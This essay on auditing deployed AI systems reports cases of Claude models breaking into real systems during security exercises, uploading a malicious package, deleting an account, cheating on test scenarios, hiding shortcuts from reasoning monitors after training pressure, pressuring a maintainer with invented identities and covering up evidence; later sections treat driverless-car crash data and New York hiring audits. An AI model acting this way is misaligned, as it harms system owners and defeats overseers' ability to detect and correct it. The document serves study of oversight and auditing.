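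- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, in four separate runs. In the most aggressive one it downloaded user records and deleted an account.
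- An internal research model broke into an outside system, then stopped when it realised that the system was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, tried to abort the task and failed because of another configuration error, then broke into somebody else's machine.

These cases are hard to turn into a rate. In July, Anthropic reported three incidents, spread across six runs, after reviewing 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. That is about one run in 23,500. The review had missed a set of runs with internet access, where the fourth incident later turned up. Anthropic then searched some 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case as severe, which makes seven in 481 million, or about one in 69 million. The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower than the first, but only because it includes many transcripts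 in which no break-in was possible. Neither rate measures how often a model breaks in when its task is impossible and the internet is open, which would be more useful to know.

Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no warning of misconduct this serious. Anthropic had never tested the model on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved using only the permitted targets, so t in the formula was zero.

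The tests may have given a faint warning, though. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which included training tasks that reward a model for accepting failure when it meets a legitimate obstacle. The version without those tasks scored slightly worse on alignment, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it, and now considers removing the tasks a mistake that probably contributed to the model's misconduct. A small difference in test scores can accompany a large difference in behaviour in situations the tests don't cover.

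### What the models wrote and what they did

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that the internet around them was simulated. It later withdrew this explanation, concluding that it should not have relied on Claude's statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

The strongest evidence against the July account comes from Mythos 5. Anthropic took each result the model had received during its run and showed it in isolation to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly made that judgement for about 1%. It could recognise the evidence but rarely did so while pursuing its task.

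Anthropic also restarted the run from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, and added signs that the target was real. The share of restarts in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it acted outside its permitted environment stayed at about 45%. A tester who used the model's stated doubts as a proxy for caution would have wrongly recorded a large improvement. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route.

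Opus 4.7 had recognised that the company was real but assumed that it had permission. It acted against the target in about 69% of restarts, and in 67% when Anthropic added a record of the company's long history. When a notice on the system stated that access was not permitted, the figure fell to 23%, and almost all of those cases involved only reading. Tests that varied how real the target looked, but not whether the model had permission, would have missed the factor that most affected this model's behaviour.

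The research model's decision to stop is weaker evidence of good conduct than it seems. When Anthropic restarted the run from just before that decision, the model stopped in only about 5.5% of the restarts. Someone who read only the original transcript could easily have concluded that the model reliably stops once it recognises a real victim.

Anthropic acknowledges that restarts have limits. The model inherits a history of misconduct from the earlier part of the run, which may make it more likely to continue. Anthropic also used AI graders to classify most of the results, so comparisons between conditions are more reliable than single percentages.

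### Testing for the same behaviour afterwards

Anthropic then built simulated versions of the situations and ran its other models in them. The table gives the share of runs in which a model took a severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag version, the share in which it tried to leave the permitted environment in a set of ordinary coding tasks, and the share in which it launched an attack in a simplified copy of the incident where an OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face.

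| Model | Capture the flag | Leaving the environment | Hugging Face copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

The newer models do much better than Mythos 5, but the order of the rest depends on the scenario. Sonnet 5 does best in the first column and Mythos 5.1 in the second. Anthropic's text calls Mythos 5 the model most likely to try to leave its environment, but the company's chart shows a higher rate for Sonnet 4.6. With 150 runs of the capture-the-flag scenario, the difference between 31% and 33% could easily be chance.

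These percentages do not estimate how often the model misbehaves in deployment, because an automated tester was actively trying to provoke misconduct and nobody knows how often real users create similar conditions. In every harmful run, the model had also written, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake. The scenario therefore cannot show whether Mythos 5 would stop if the victims were real or find an excuse to continue, which was the central question about the model.

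The zeros in the last column would be weak evidence by themselves, since the scenario might have been too difficult or too obviously a trap. But Anthropic also ran the scenario on a version of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained to cheat on its tasks, and that model attacked in 38% of runs. Most tests have no known violator like this for comparison. A single clean run is only about 1.6 times as likely from a model that never attacks as from the cheating version, but ten independent clean runs are about 120 times as likely. Ten clean runs are therefore good evidence that a model is not like the cheating version, though it could still be dangerous in some other way.

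Anthropic now includes these scenarios in its standard pre-release tests and has published the Mythos 5 transcript for other researchers. Both steps are sensible, but a later model's training data may include accounts of the case, which would make a clean result from that model weaker evidence than the same result today.

### A cheating rate over 25 scenarios

Relying on a single percentage is even more tempting when it appears in a ranking. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a measure of how often AI agents cheat across 25 test scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

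The gap between the top and bottom models is too large to come from chance differences between runs. A company choosing an agent for work like these scenarios has good reason to prefer GPT-6.2 Astra to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The smaller gaps are much harder to interpret. If all 25 scenarios have the same number of runs, a model that cheats on every run of one scenario and never in the others scores 4%, and a model that cheats on every run of two scenarios scores 8%. The difference between Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon could therefore come from a single scenario, and replacing that scenario could remove it. A model could also score 4% by cheating occasionally in all 25 scenarios, which would be a very different problem for a customer.

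Running the same 25 scenarios more often would not help much with this, because it would measure the model's behaviour in those scenarios more precisely without adding new ones. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of the kinds of work agents do, and a model never cheated in any of them, it could still cheat regularly in up to 11% of all kinds of work. Testers don't usually choose scenarios at random, and for good reason, because most ordinary tasks offer little opportunity to cheat. The measured rate of cheating therefore depends on which scenarios they chose as well as on the model.

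Prompt wording can also affect how often a model cheats. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave agents machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts planted in them. When the prompt drew attention to whether the method was valid, cheating fell by 5.0 to 8.9 percentage points across four models, but the drop was statistically clear only for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the largest one. Cheating was far more common in these tests than among Gray Swan's best models, so the effect might be smaller for those models. Still, a user who writes prompts differently from the testers should expect a different rate of cheating.

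A cheating rate also combines different kinds of conduct. In *BAITBENCH*, two AI judges agreed that an agent had cheated in 681 runs. In 291 of these, the agent had described the shortcut in writing and presented it as a successful strategy. In others, it had questioned whether the method was valid, discussed only whether the result would generalise, or shown no sign of noticing the shortcut. A developer would treat deliberate cheating quite differently from a failure to notice the shortcut, but the rate counts them equally.

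Evaluation awareness makes the low cheating rates at the top of Gray Swan's ranking less certain than the high rates at the bottom. A model that cheats in more than half of its runs does so even under test, but a low rate doesn't establish how a model behaves elsewhere. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate, at 0.8%. This may be entirely genuine, but according to its system card, the model is more likely than its predecessor to recognise tests.

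### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Monitoring avoids some of these problems because it observes real use. Many monitors read a model's written reasoning, where models have often described their shortcuts openly. According to thezvi, Google considers reading this reasoning one of its most effective techniques. It works only as long as models keep describing what they are doing in their reasoning.

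*CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI study from March 2025, tested the effects of using a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning to train that model. A little of this training made agents more capable and better behaved. With too much, the agents learned to keep their intentions out of the written reasoning while still cheating at a significant rate. *CoT Monitoring* recommends that developers avoid strong training pressure on the reasoning, even if this means giving up some improvement in behaviour.

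Google later applied such pressure by accident, when a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, presented the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes there. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main passage. To estimate the effect, Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any production model, and found three changes from beginning to end:

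- The frequency of words associated with cheating in the model's reasoning fell by 61%.
- Features of the model's solutions that are associated with cheating became 26% more common.
- The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% figure is a relative fall in how often certain words appeared, not in the number of shortcuts or the number that the model openly discussed. The 11.2% and 36.4% figures are shares of the shortcuts the model took, not of all its attempts, so they would stay the same if the model took ten times as many shortcuts and mentioned the same proportion of them.

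To combine the three figures roughly, suppose there were 100 shortcuts at the beginning and they became 26% more common, in line with the features in the solutions. Of the 126 at the end, about 46 would be unmentioned, up from about 11, and about 80 would be openly discussed, down from about 89. Open discussion would thus have fallen by only about 10%, presumably with fewer telltale words in each case. A monitor that counted those words would have shown a 61% improvement while cheating rose by about a quarter.

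Google compared this with a similar run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning. The model's mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant in that run, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning it. One pair of small runs is not enough to predict the size of the effect in a production model, but the effect was in the same direction as in the OpenAI study, as one would expect from Goodhart's law.

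Anthropic has made the same mistake as Google. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of the written reasoning of Anthropic's Mythos model to the training reward. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. This alone does not show that those models hide their conduct, but an auditor who relies on their reasoning should know about it.

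Written reasoning can also become less informative without any such error. Inc. Russia reports that an OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra found newer models increasingly able to solve hard problems without writing out the intermediate steps. The researchers did not take this as a sign of deception. In some of their trials, models with more control over their written reasoning were no better at getting past monitors. But a monitor has less to read when a model writes less, whatever the reason.

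### One blocked decision in 47,000

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that monitoring had blocked about one agent decision in 47,000. Misconduct may well be rare, but an insensitive monitor would produce the same figure if misconduct were frequent.

Let p be the true share of decisions that are violations, d the share of violations that the monitor blocks, and f the share of harmless decisions that it blocks by mistake. The rate of blocked decisions is then

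alert rate = p × d + (1 − p) × f

One equation cannot determine three unknowns. If there are no false alarms, p is the alert rate divided by d, and the same report is consistent with every row of this table.

| Share of violations the monitor blocks | Violations per million decisions | Violations that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21 | 0 |
| 50% | 43 | 21 |
| 10% | 213 | 191 |
| 1% | 2,128 | 2,106 |

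False alarms push the estimate in the other direction. If 20 of every 21 blocked decisions were harmless and the monitor caught every violation, there would be only one violation per million decisions. A developer can check for false alarms by having people review the blocked decisions. Missed violations are much harder to find because they are somewhere among the other 46,999 decisions. An auditor usually has to plant known violations to estimate how many the monitor misses.

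Very low values of d are plausible. Anthropic ran one of its existing offline monitors, which review transcripts after the event, on the record of the Mythos 5 break-in. It flagged about 1% of the model's actions, and Anthropic concluded that it would probably have missed the incident, because the model's insistence that everything was simulated had misled the monitor. Given the actions without the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. For Opus 4.7, it flagged about half of the actions during the attack even with the reasoning included. A detection rate measured on one model may therefore be badly wrong for another.

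The UK's AI Security Institute found a similar effect in a simulation. According to Exame, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the violations when it reviewed records of GPT-6 Astra's work, and 51% when it also received the full written reasoning. OpenAI's system card does not state how many records this comparison covered or why the monitor got worse, so the exact figures should be treated with caution. In other experiments that Exame describes, reading the reasoning helped monitors find problems that the actions alone did not reveal. Giving a monitor more information can therefore make it more or less accurate, and developers have to measure the effect in each case.

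Even with a high detection rate, an alert is evidence of a violation only if it is more likely when a violation occurs than when one doesn't. Anthropic's classifiers for cyberattacks would have stopped all three break-ins it tested them on, within the first few thousand words of each session. But they probably reacted to the instructions, which described an attack exercise, so they would have stopped an honest run of the same exercise just as quickly. An alert that is equally likely in both cases has a likelihood ratio of 1. This also explains why Anthropic does not use these classifiers in cybersecurity tests, where they would flag almost everything.

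*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes monitors that Anthropic built after the incidents, which stop a run when a model probes the limits of its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. The monitors reliably catch the behaviour in the known cases, but Anthropic designed them with those cases in mind, so this is better evidence that they would stop a repetition than that they would stop something new.

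The alert rate also depends on whether it is measured per decision or per session. Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions in its run. If every session were that long, one blocked decision in 47,000 would mean one in every 25 sessions. If a typical session had ten decisions, it would mean one in every 4,700 sessions. A developer could also halve its alert rate per decision, without changing its models or its monitor, by giving its agents twice as much routine work.

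## Outcome records of driverless cars and hiring software

A verifier can avoid some of the problems of test scores and alert rates by counting the harm that an AI system causes. Few deployed AI systems have an outcome record good enough for this, and driverless cars have the best one. They share the streets with human drivers, whose crashes police have recorded for decades, and federal rules require driverless car operators to report crashes. This evidence is much stronger than a test score, but it took years of driving to collect, and it leaves out dangerous driving that hurt nobody.

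### How often a human took over

For years the best-known public measure of driverless cars was disengagements rather than crashes. Since 2014, California has required companies that test the cars to report each disengagement, meaning each time a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or another concern. Many people ranked the companies by test miles per disengagement.

The number of miles per disengagement depends on the safety drivers and the route as well as on the car. Suppose two companies each test identical cars for 100,000 miles. The first tells its safety drivers to take over whenever they are in doubt, and they do so 100 times, or once every 1,000 miles. The second tells them to wait until a crash looks likely, and they do so 10 times, or once every 10,000 miles. The second company's figure is ten times better, although its test is probably more dangerous. A company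 could also improve its figure by testing on quiet suburban roads. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) describes the disengagement reports as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

Coverage was also poor. The reports for the year to November 2025 include more than 9 million test miles, but they leave out simulations, private roads, other states and commercial service, so the measure stops when a company's cars begin to carry the public.

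California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must report system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking, miles travelled and more of their collisions. Police can also send a company a notice of noncompliance when one of its cars commits a moving violation. Some provisions take effect later than others.

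The department's February proposal defined hard braking as slowing by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles an hour), with deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on roads with a limit of 35 miles an hour or more. This count doesn't depend on how nervous a safety driver is, but it is still a proxy, because it includes a car that brakes hard for a child in the road and misses one that fails to brake.

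### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

A crash rate needs a mileage figure, and Waymo, the robotaxi company that Alphabet owns, publishes its mileage voluntarily. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. Its benchmark for human drivers is 3.77, so the reduction is

1 − 0.67/3.77 = 82%

Waymo had about 180 injury crashes, while human drivers at the benchmark rate would have had about 1,020 over the same distance. Crash counts that don't account for mileage can give the opposite impression. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the company added cars, while its crash rate per million miles was falling.

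Waymo's benchmark covers all human drivers in the areas where it operates, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. This is the right comparison for judging whether replacing average drivers prevents injuries, but a low standard for judging whether the cars drive as well as a sober professional. Nobody publishes the crash and mileage figures for taxi drivers needed to test the latter. The age of the human drivers' cars seems to matter little. In an insurance study of 25 million miles that Waymo cites, its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than human drivers of newer cars.

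Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or vehicles. In 2022, American police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo's rate counts its own vehicles in crashes, so it should be compared with the rate for crashed vehicles. Comparing it with the rate for crashes would make Waymo look about 1.8 times worse than it is.

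Waymo matches the human figures to the roads its cars use by leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the parts of each city where the cars drive most. The human benchmark differs greatly by city, at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. The main comparison does not adjust for the time of day, but a separate Waymo study of 127 million miles does. Awan (2026), in *Waymo research*, reports that the cars had 359 fewer injury crashes than people driving in the same places at the same hours. That is 2.8 fewer per million miles, close to the 3.1 in the main comparison, so differences in driving hours probably do not explain the result.

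Police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes between human drivers, while Waymo must report every crash in which anyone alleges an injury. Waymo therefore raises the human benchmark to account for the unreported crashes. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 3.77 × 0.68 = 2.56, and the reduction would fall from 82% to 74%.

Another possible distortion is that many of the cars are empty. An empty car that hits a wall injures nobody, which lowers the injury rate without any improvement in driving. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, does not correct for this. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, notes that the institute's researchers identified the problem but treated it as impossible to adjust for. Jang measured it for driverless cars from several companies and found that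 about half of their crashes happened with no passenger aboard. Among the crashes Jang compared, 28% of those involving driverless cars caused an injury, versus 66% of those involving human drivers. The driverless figure rose to 44% when the car had passengers, so empty seats accounted for about 42% of the gap.

Empty seats are unlikely to explain most of the reduction in Waymo's injury crashes. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment. This comparison uses no correction for underreporting.

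### Who did the analysis

Waymo produced these figures about itself, which is a good reason for caution. But it uses methods from peer-reviewed papers, and it publishes its mileage by area and the federal report number of each crash so that others can repeat the calculation.

The best independent evidence comes from IIHS, which insurers fund. Its researchers examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. For all crashes that a person would normally report to the police, the reduction was smaller, at 68%. This reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers. The Austin sample was small, and the whole analysis is based on 64 driverless crashes.

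IIHS still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage and on companies for descriptions of the crashes, which can be incomplete. Jang used a language model to classify whether each crash was serious enough to report to the police, based on the companies' written accounts. In 20 of the 112 crashes with an airbag deployment, the account didn't mention the airbag and the model classified the crash as not serious enough to report. Separate fields in the same federal reports recorded the deployments, so a researcher who read only the accounts would have missed these 20.

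IIHS identified 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving Zoox vehicles, but neither company had published its driverless mileage, so outsiders could not calculate a crash rate for either. California's new mileage requirement should help with this.

### How many miles rare harms require

Injury crashes are common enough for a fleet to build up good evidence fairly quickly, but deaths are not. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill fewer people than human drivers do. Their starting point was the American rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the same 3/n rule that applies to a clean sample of AI sessions, a fleet without a single death would need

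3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

to show a lower rate with 95% confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. The human rate has hardly changed since: NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts it at 1.10 for 2025.

The table applies the rule to more common outcomes. The first three rates are Waymo's benchmarks for its own cities, and the last is the national rate for 2013.

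| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed without a single case |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crash | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Crash with an airbag deployment | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million |

Waymo's 271 million miles are just short of the 275 million required, a figure that is enough only if nobody dies. One death, whoever caused it, raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. Waymo does not compare deaths separately because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result.

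The safer a fleet is, the fewer miles it has to drive to prove it. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with a death rate 20% below that of human drivers would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving that it was better. A fleet with a death rate 80% lower would have an 87% chance of proving it within 578 million miles. Waymo may therefore be able to show a lower death rate fairly soon if its cars prevent deaths as well as they prevent injuries.

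The national rate is also a crude standard for a fleet in a few cities. Awan reports that on surface streets, drivers in Memphis are involved in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston, and that the national average is about three times too high for Boston and three times too low for Memphis. Using local rates, the 275 million miles would become roughly 825 million in Boston and 92 million in Memphis.

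A record this long also mixes old software with new. Suppose an update doubled Waymo's rate of injury crashes. After another 10 million miles, the rate for the whole record would have risen only from 0.67 to 0.69 per million miles. The company could notice the change much sooner by looking at the new miles alone, but the sample would again be small. A new version could be in use for years before it had driven enough miles for anyone to judge its death rate separately.

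### Freeway closures and recalls

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways despite the crash record, calling their freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) describes the two incidents behind the decision. On 5 November, three cars drove into a construction zone on US Route 101. The next day, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. Waymo replied that the construction-zone encounters had involved no injuries or collisions, and suspended freeway rides in other states too.

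Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. It paused freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that these steps followed more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed freeway work zones. The cars returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. Another case four months later was strong evidence that the fix had not fully worked.

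No one could have predicted any of this from the 82% figure, because a car that enters a closed work zone and leaves without hitting anyone adds nothing to an injury rate. The comparison also excludes freeways, because Waymo has driven too few miles on them, so even a serious crash in the closure would not have counted. The crash record is still good evidence that the cars injure fewer people on city streets, and it is compatible with the ban, which responds to a specific failure on a different kind of road.

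CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 after several had passed school buses with their red lights flashing and stop arms out. If a fleet did this 1,000 times, with a one in 10,000 chance of hitting a child each time, there would be a 90% chance that nobody was hurt and the violations never appeared in the injury record. Waymo also recalled more than 3,000 cars because its software had led some of them into standing water.

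Human drivers also wander into roadworks and try to get round police cars, and without a rate for each group, nobody can tell from anecdotes whether Waymo's cars do so more often. That would be a strong objection to a claim that Waymo's cars are worse than people on freeways, but it is a much weaker objection to the ban, which the department imposed because the same violation had recurred after corrective action. Workers in a closed lane depend on cars staying out, and a regulator who waited for an injury rate could act only after some of them had been hurt.

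The new notices of noncompliance could eventually provide a record of violations that harm nobody. But they will include only violations that police officers see, so comparing companies will require an estimate of the share that officers miss.

### The ratio in New York's hiring law

Hiring software also produces results that an auditor can count, though the harm is harder to recognise than a crash. New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers who use automated tools to select candidates. These employers must commission an independent bias audit of the tools each year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* calls the law one of the first in the world to require an independent bias audit of an algorithmic system.

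The city's rules specify what the auditor calculates, the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool advances 200 of 500 men (40%) and 150 of 500 women (30%), the ratio for women is 0.75. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of them. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

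A ratio near 1 is weak evidence that a tool treats applicants fairly, because a tool that chose people at random would also score close to 1 while ignoring their qualifications. The ratio also leaves out age and disability, people whom the job advertisement never reached, and any decisions managers make after the software has finished.

The rules let several employers share one audit, and pooling their data can also hide bias. Suppose one employer's tool advances 50% of men and 25% of women, and another's advances 25% of men and 50% of women. If both employers have the same number of male applicants and the same number of female applicants, the combined ratio is 1, although each employer's ratio is 0.5.

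Researchers have had trouble establishing even whether employers carry out the audits. In a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. But the law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no published audit may be breaking the law, may use no such tool, or may have concluded that the law does not cover its tool. The researchers called this ambiguity "null compliance", and because of it nobody can calculate a compliance rate from the 18 reports.

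The city did little to resolve the uncertainty. The state comptroller audited its enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the city had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The number of violations found can therefore depend more on who conducts the review than on how employers behave.

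Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the city did little proactive enforcement and handled complaints inconsistently. According to the comptroller's newsletter, reproduced by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had particular difficulty when employers did not disclose that they used AI. Applicants often did not know that software had screened them, so they had no reason to complain, and a low number of complaints was not evidence that employers were following the law.

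## How to audit a deployed AI system without losing sight of the behaviour

New York's hiring law specifies which ratio auditors must calculate but largely leaves employers to decide whether the law applies to them. An audit can avoid such a gap by defining the behaviour before choosing what to measure. Suppose a developer has promised that its AI agents do not enter computer systems without permission, and its agents carry out 10 million runs in three months. A run is one agent's work on one task, from start to finish. Auditing this promise takes eight steps.

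### 1. Define a violation

The promise leaves open what "enter" means and whose permission counts. A workable definition is that an agent enters a system when it reads data, changes data or runs commands that the system's owner has restricted to authorised users. Only the owner can give permission, so a user cannot authorise an agent to fetch restricted figures from a competitor's server. The promise does not apply to machines the developer has set up as targets, or to security tests the owner has ordered.

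The definition of a violation should not depend on what the agent believed. The Claude models that broke into real systems in 2026 had often written that those systems were simulated, so a definition that made an exception for that belief would have excused most of the break-ins. The auditor can still record what the agent wrote, because it may help explain the cause.

Auditors can use real incidents to test a definition. A summary published alongside Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how Claude, without being asked, got around a paywall to collect vote counts from Georgia. This is a violation under the definition above, because only people who paid had access to the data. Another summary from the same source describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a software maintainer into approving malicious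 code. That agent tried to get in but may not have succeeded, so the auditor should count attempts separately from entries.

Two reviewers can then independently classify the same 50 borderline runs. If they disagree on 15, the wording is still too vague. The auditor should revise the wording before anyone looks at the real sample, because afterwards both sides will know which wording favours them.

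### 2. List every run

The promise covers all of the developer's agents, including those that employees use and those still in training. For the example, the list might look like this:

| Kind of run | Runs in three months | Runs with complete logs |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' use | 6,000,000 | 5,900,000 |
| Employees' use | 1,000,000 | 950,000 |
| Training and tests | 3,000,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 8,350,000 |

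Developers can easily overlook runs that never reach a customer. According to METR's *Updates*, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents and found several. OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when they began, but it now monitors all such runs of its most capable models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a gap in a different safeguard at Anthropic. An auditor who examined only the public product would have missed both gaps.

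The auditor can check that the list of runs is complete by comparing it with records the developer keeps for other reasons, such as records of chip use. If the chips were in use for a million hours and the listed runs account for 940,000, the developer must explain the other 60,000. The agents must also be unable to alter the logs. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and urged developers to protect their logging tools as critical security infrastructure.

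A random sample of 10,000 logged runs would cover only 0.12% of them, but its precision depends almost entirely on its size, not on the share sampled. The 1.65 million runs without complete logs are a much bigger problem than the small share, because the sample provides no evidence about them. The audit report should therefore give both the sample size and the number of runs without complete logs.

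Outsiders rarely get logs or incident counts. Casar (2026), a US congressman, complained in a letter to Anthropic that it had released no logs. He also wrote that it had not answered his question about how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised containers in the past year.

An incomplete list can also delay the discovery of a violation by months. Anthropic's first review missed the January 2026 Claude break-in, which the company did not discover until August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

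### 3. Write down the argument

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An auditor can use the same form for a claim about compliance, writing out each inference and, next to it, the observation that would invalidate it.

| Step in the argument | Observation that would defeat it |
|---|---|
| The logs cover the runs they are supposed to cover | Chip use that matches no logged run |
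| The sample is typical of the logged runs | Evidence that staff knew which runs the auditor would draw |
| Reviewers notice most violations | Reviewers miss many violations that the auditor has planted |
| The measured rate still applies | A new model or a new kind of task since the sample |

If the auditor is 95% sure of each of the four steps, and the doubts are independent, the probability that all four hold is about 81%. An auditor who considers the steps one at a time can easily be too confident overall.

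A report from outside can also defeat the argument. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the hack as it happened. If an auditor had asked the company that week for a list of known break-ins, the list would have omitted the most important one.

Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risk is an early example of such an argument. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic's report argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible". Anthropic had an internal team and METR review the report. Both agreed with the level of risk but questioned some of the evidence and reasoning. They could make that distinction only because the reasoning was written down.

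A later review by METR (2026) was much more critical. It concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI automating research, which rested partly on a staff survey. One reason was that the survey's sample was too small and its questions were not detailed enough. The review found Anthropic's evidence too weak to establish that the risk was low, but it did not show that the risk was high.

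### 4. Choose proxies with different weaknesses

Transcripts are the most direct evidence that an AI agent has broken into a computer, but reviewers may overlook the break-in or believe the agent's excuses. Network records show which machines the agent contacted, whatever it wrote about them, but rarely show whether it had permission. The owners of those machines know whether they gave permission, but many of them never notice an intrusion. The auditor can use all three sources, along with staged tests for situations that are rare in real use.

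Adding a second monitor of the same kind may achieve very little. Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of violations. If their misses are independent, only 4% of violations get past both. But if both read the agent's written reasoning and the same excuses mislead them, nearly 20% may get past both.

Auditors can also use two methods with different weaknesses to estimate how many violations both have missed. Suppose transcript reviewers find 40 violations and network records reveal 30, with 24 violations found by both. The reviewers caught 24 of the 30 in the network records, or 80%. If they caught 80% of all violations, the total is 40/0.8 = 50. The two methods together have found 46 of these and missed 4. If the methods share a weakness, the true total is higher.

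### 5. Draw unannounced samples from real use

The auditor should choose the runs at random after the three months are over, from a list the developer can no longer change. Neither the staff nor the agents can then behave better in the chosen runs than in the rest. Sampling real use also makes evaluation awareness less of a problem, just as road tests did for diesel cars that could detect laboratory tests.

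A random sample may contain very few risky situations, so the auditor may want to draw extra runs from those. The auditor then needs to correct the overall rate for how often each situation occurs in deployment, as with a score from staged tests.

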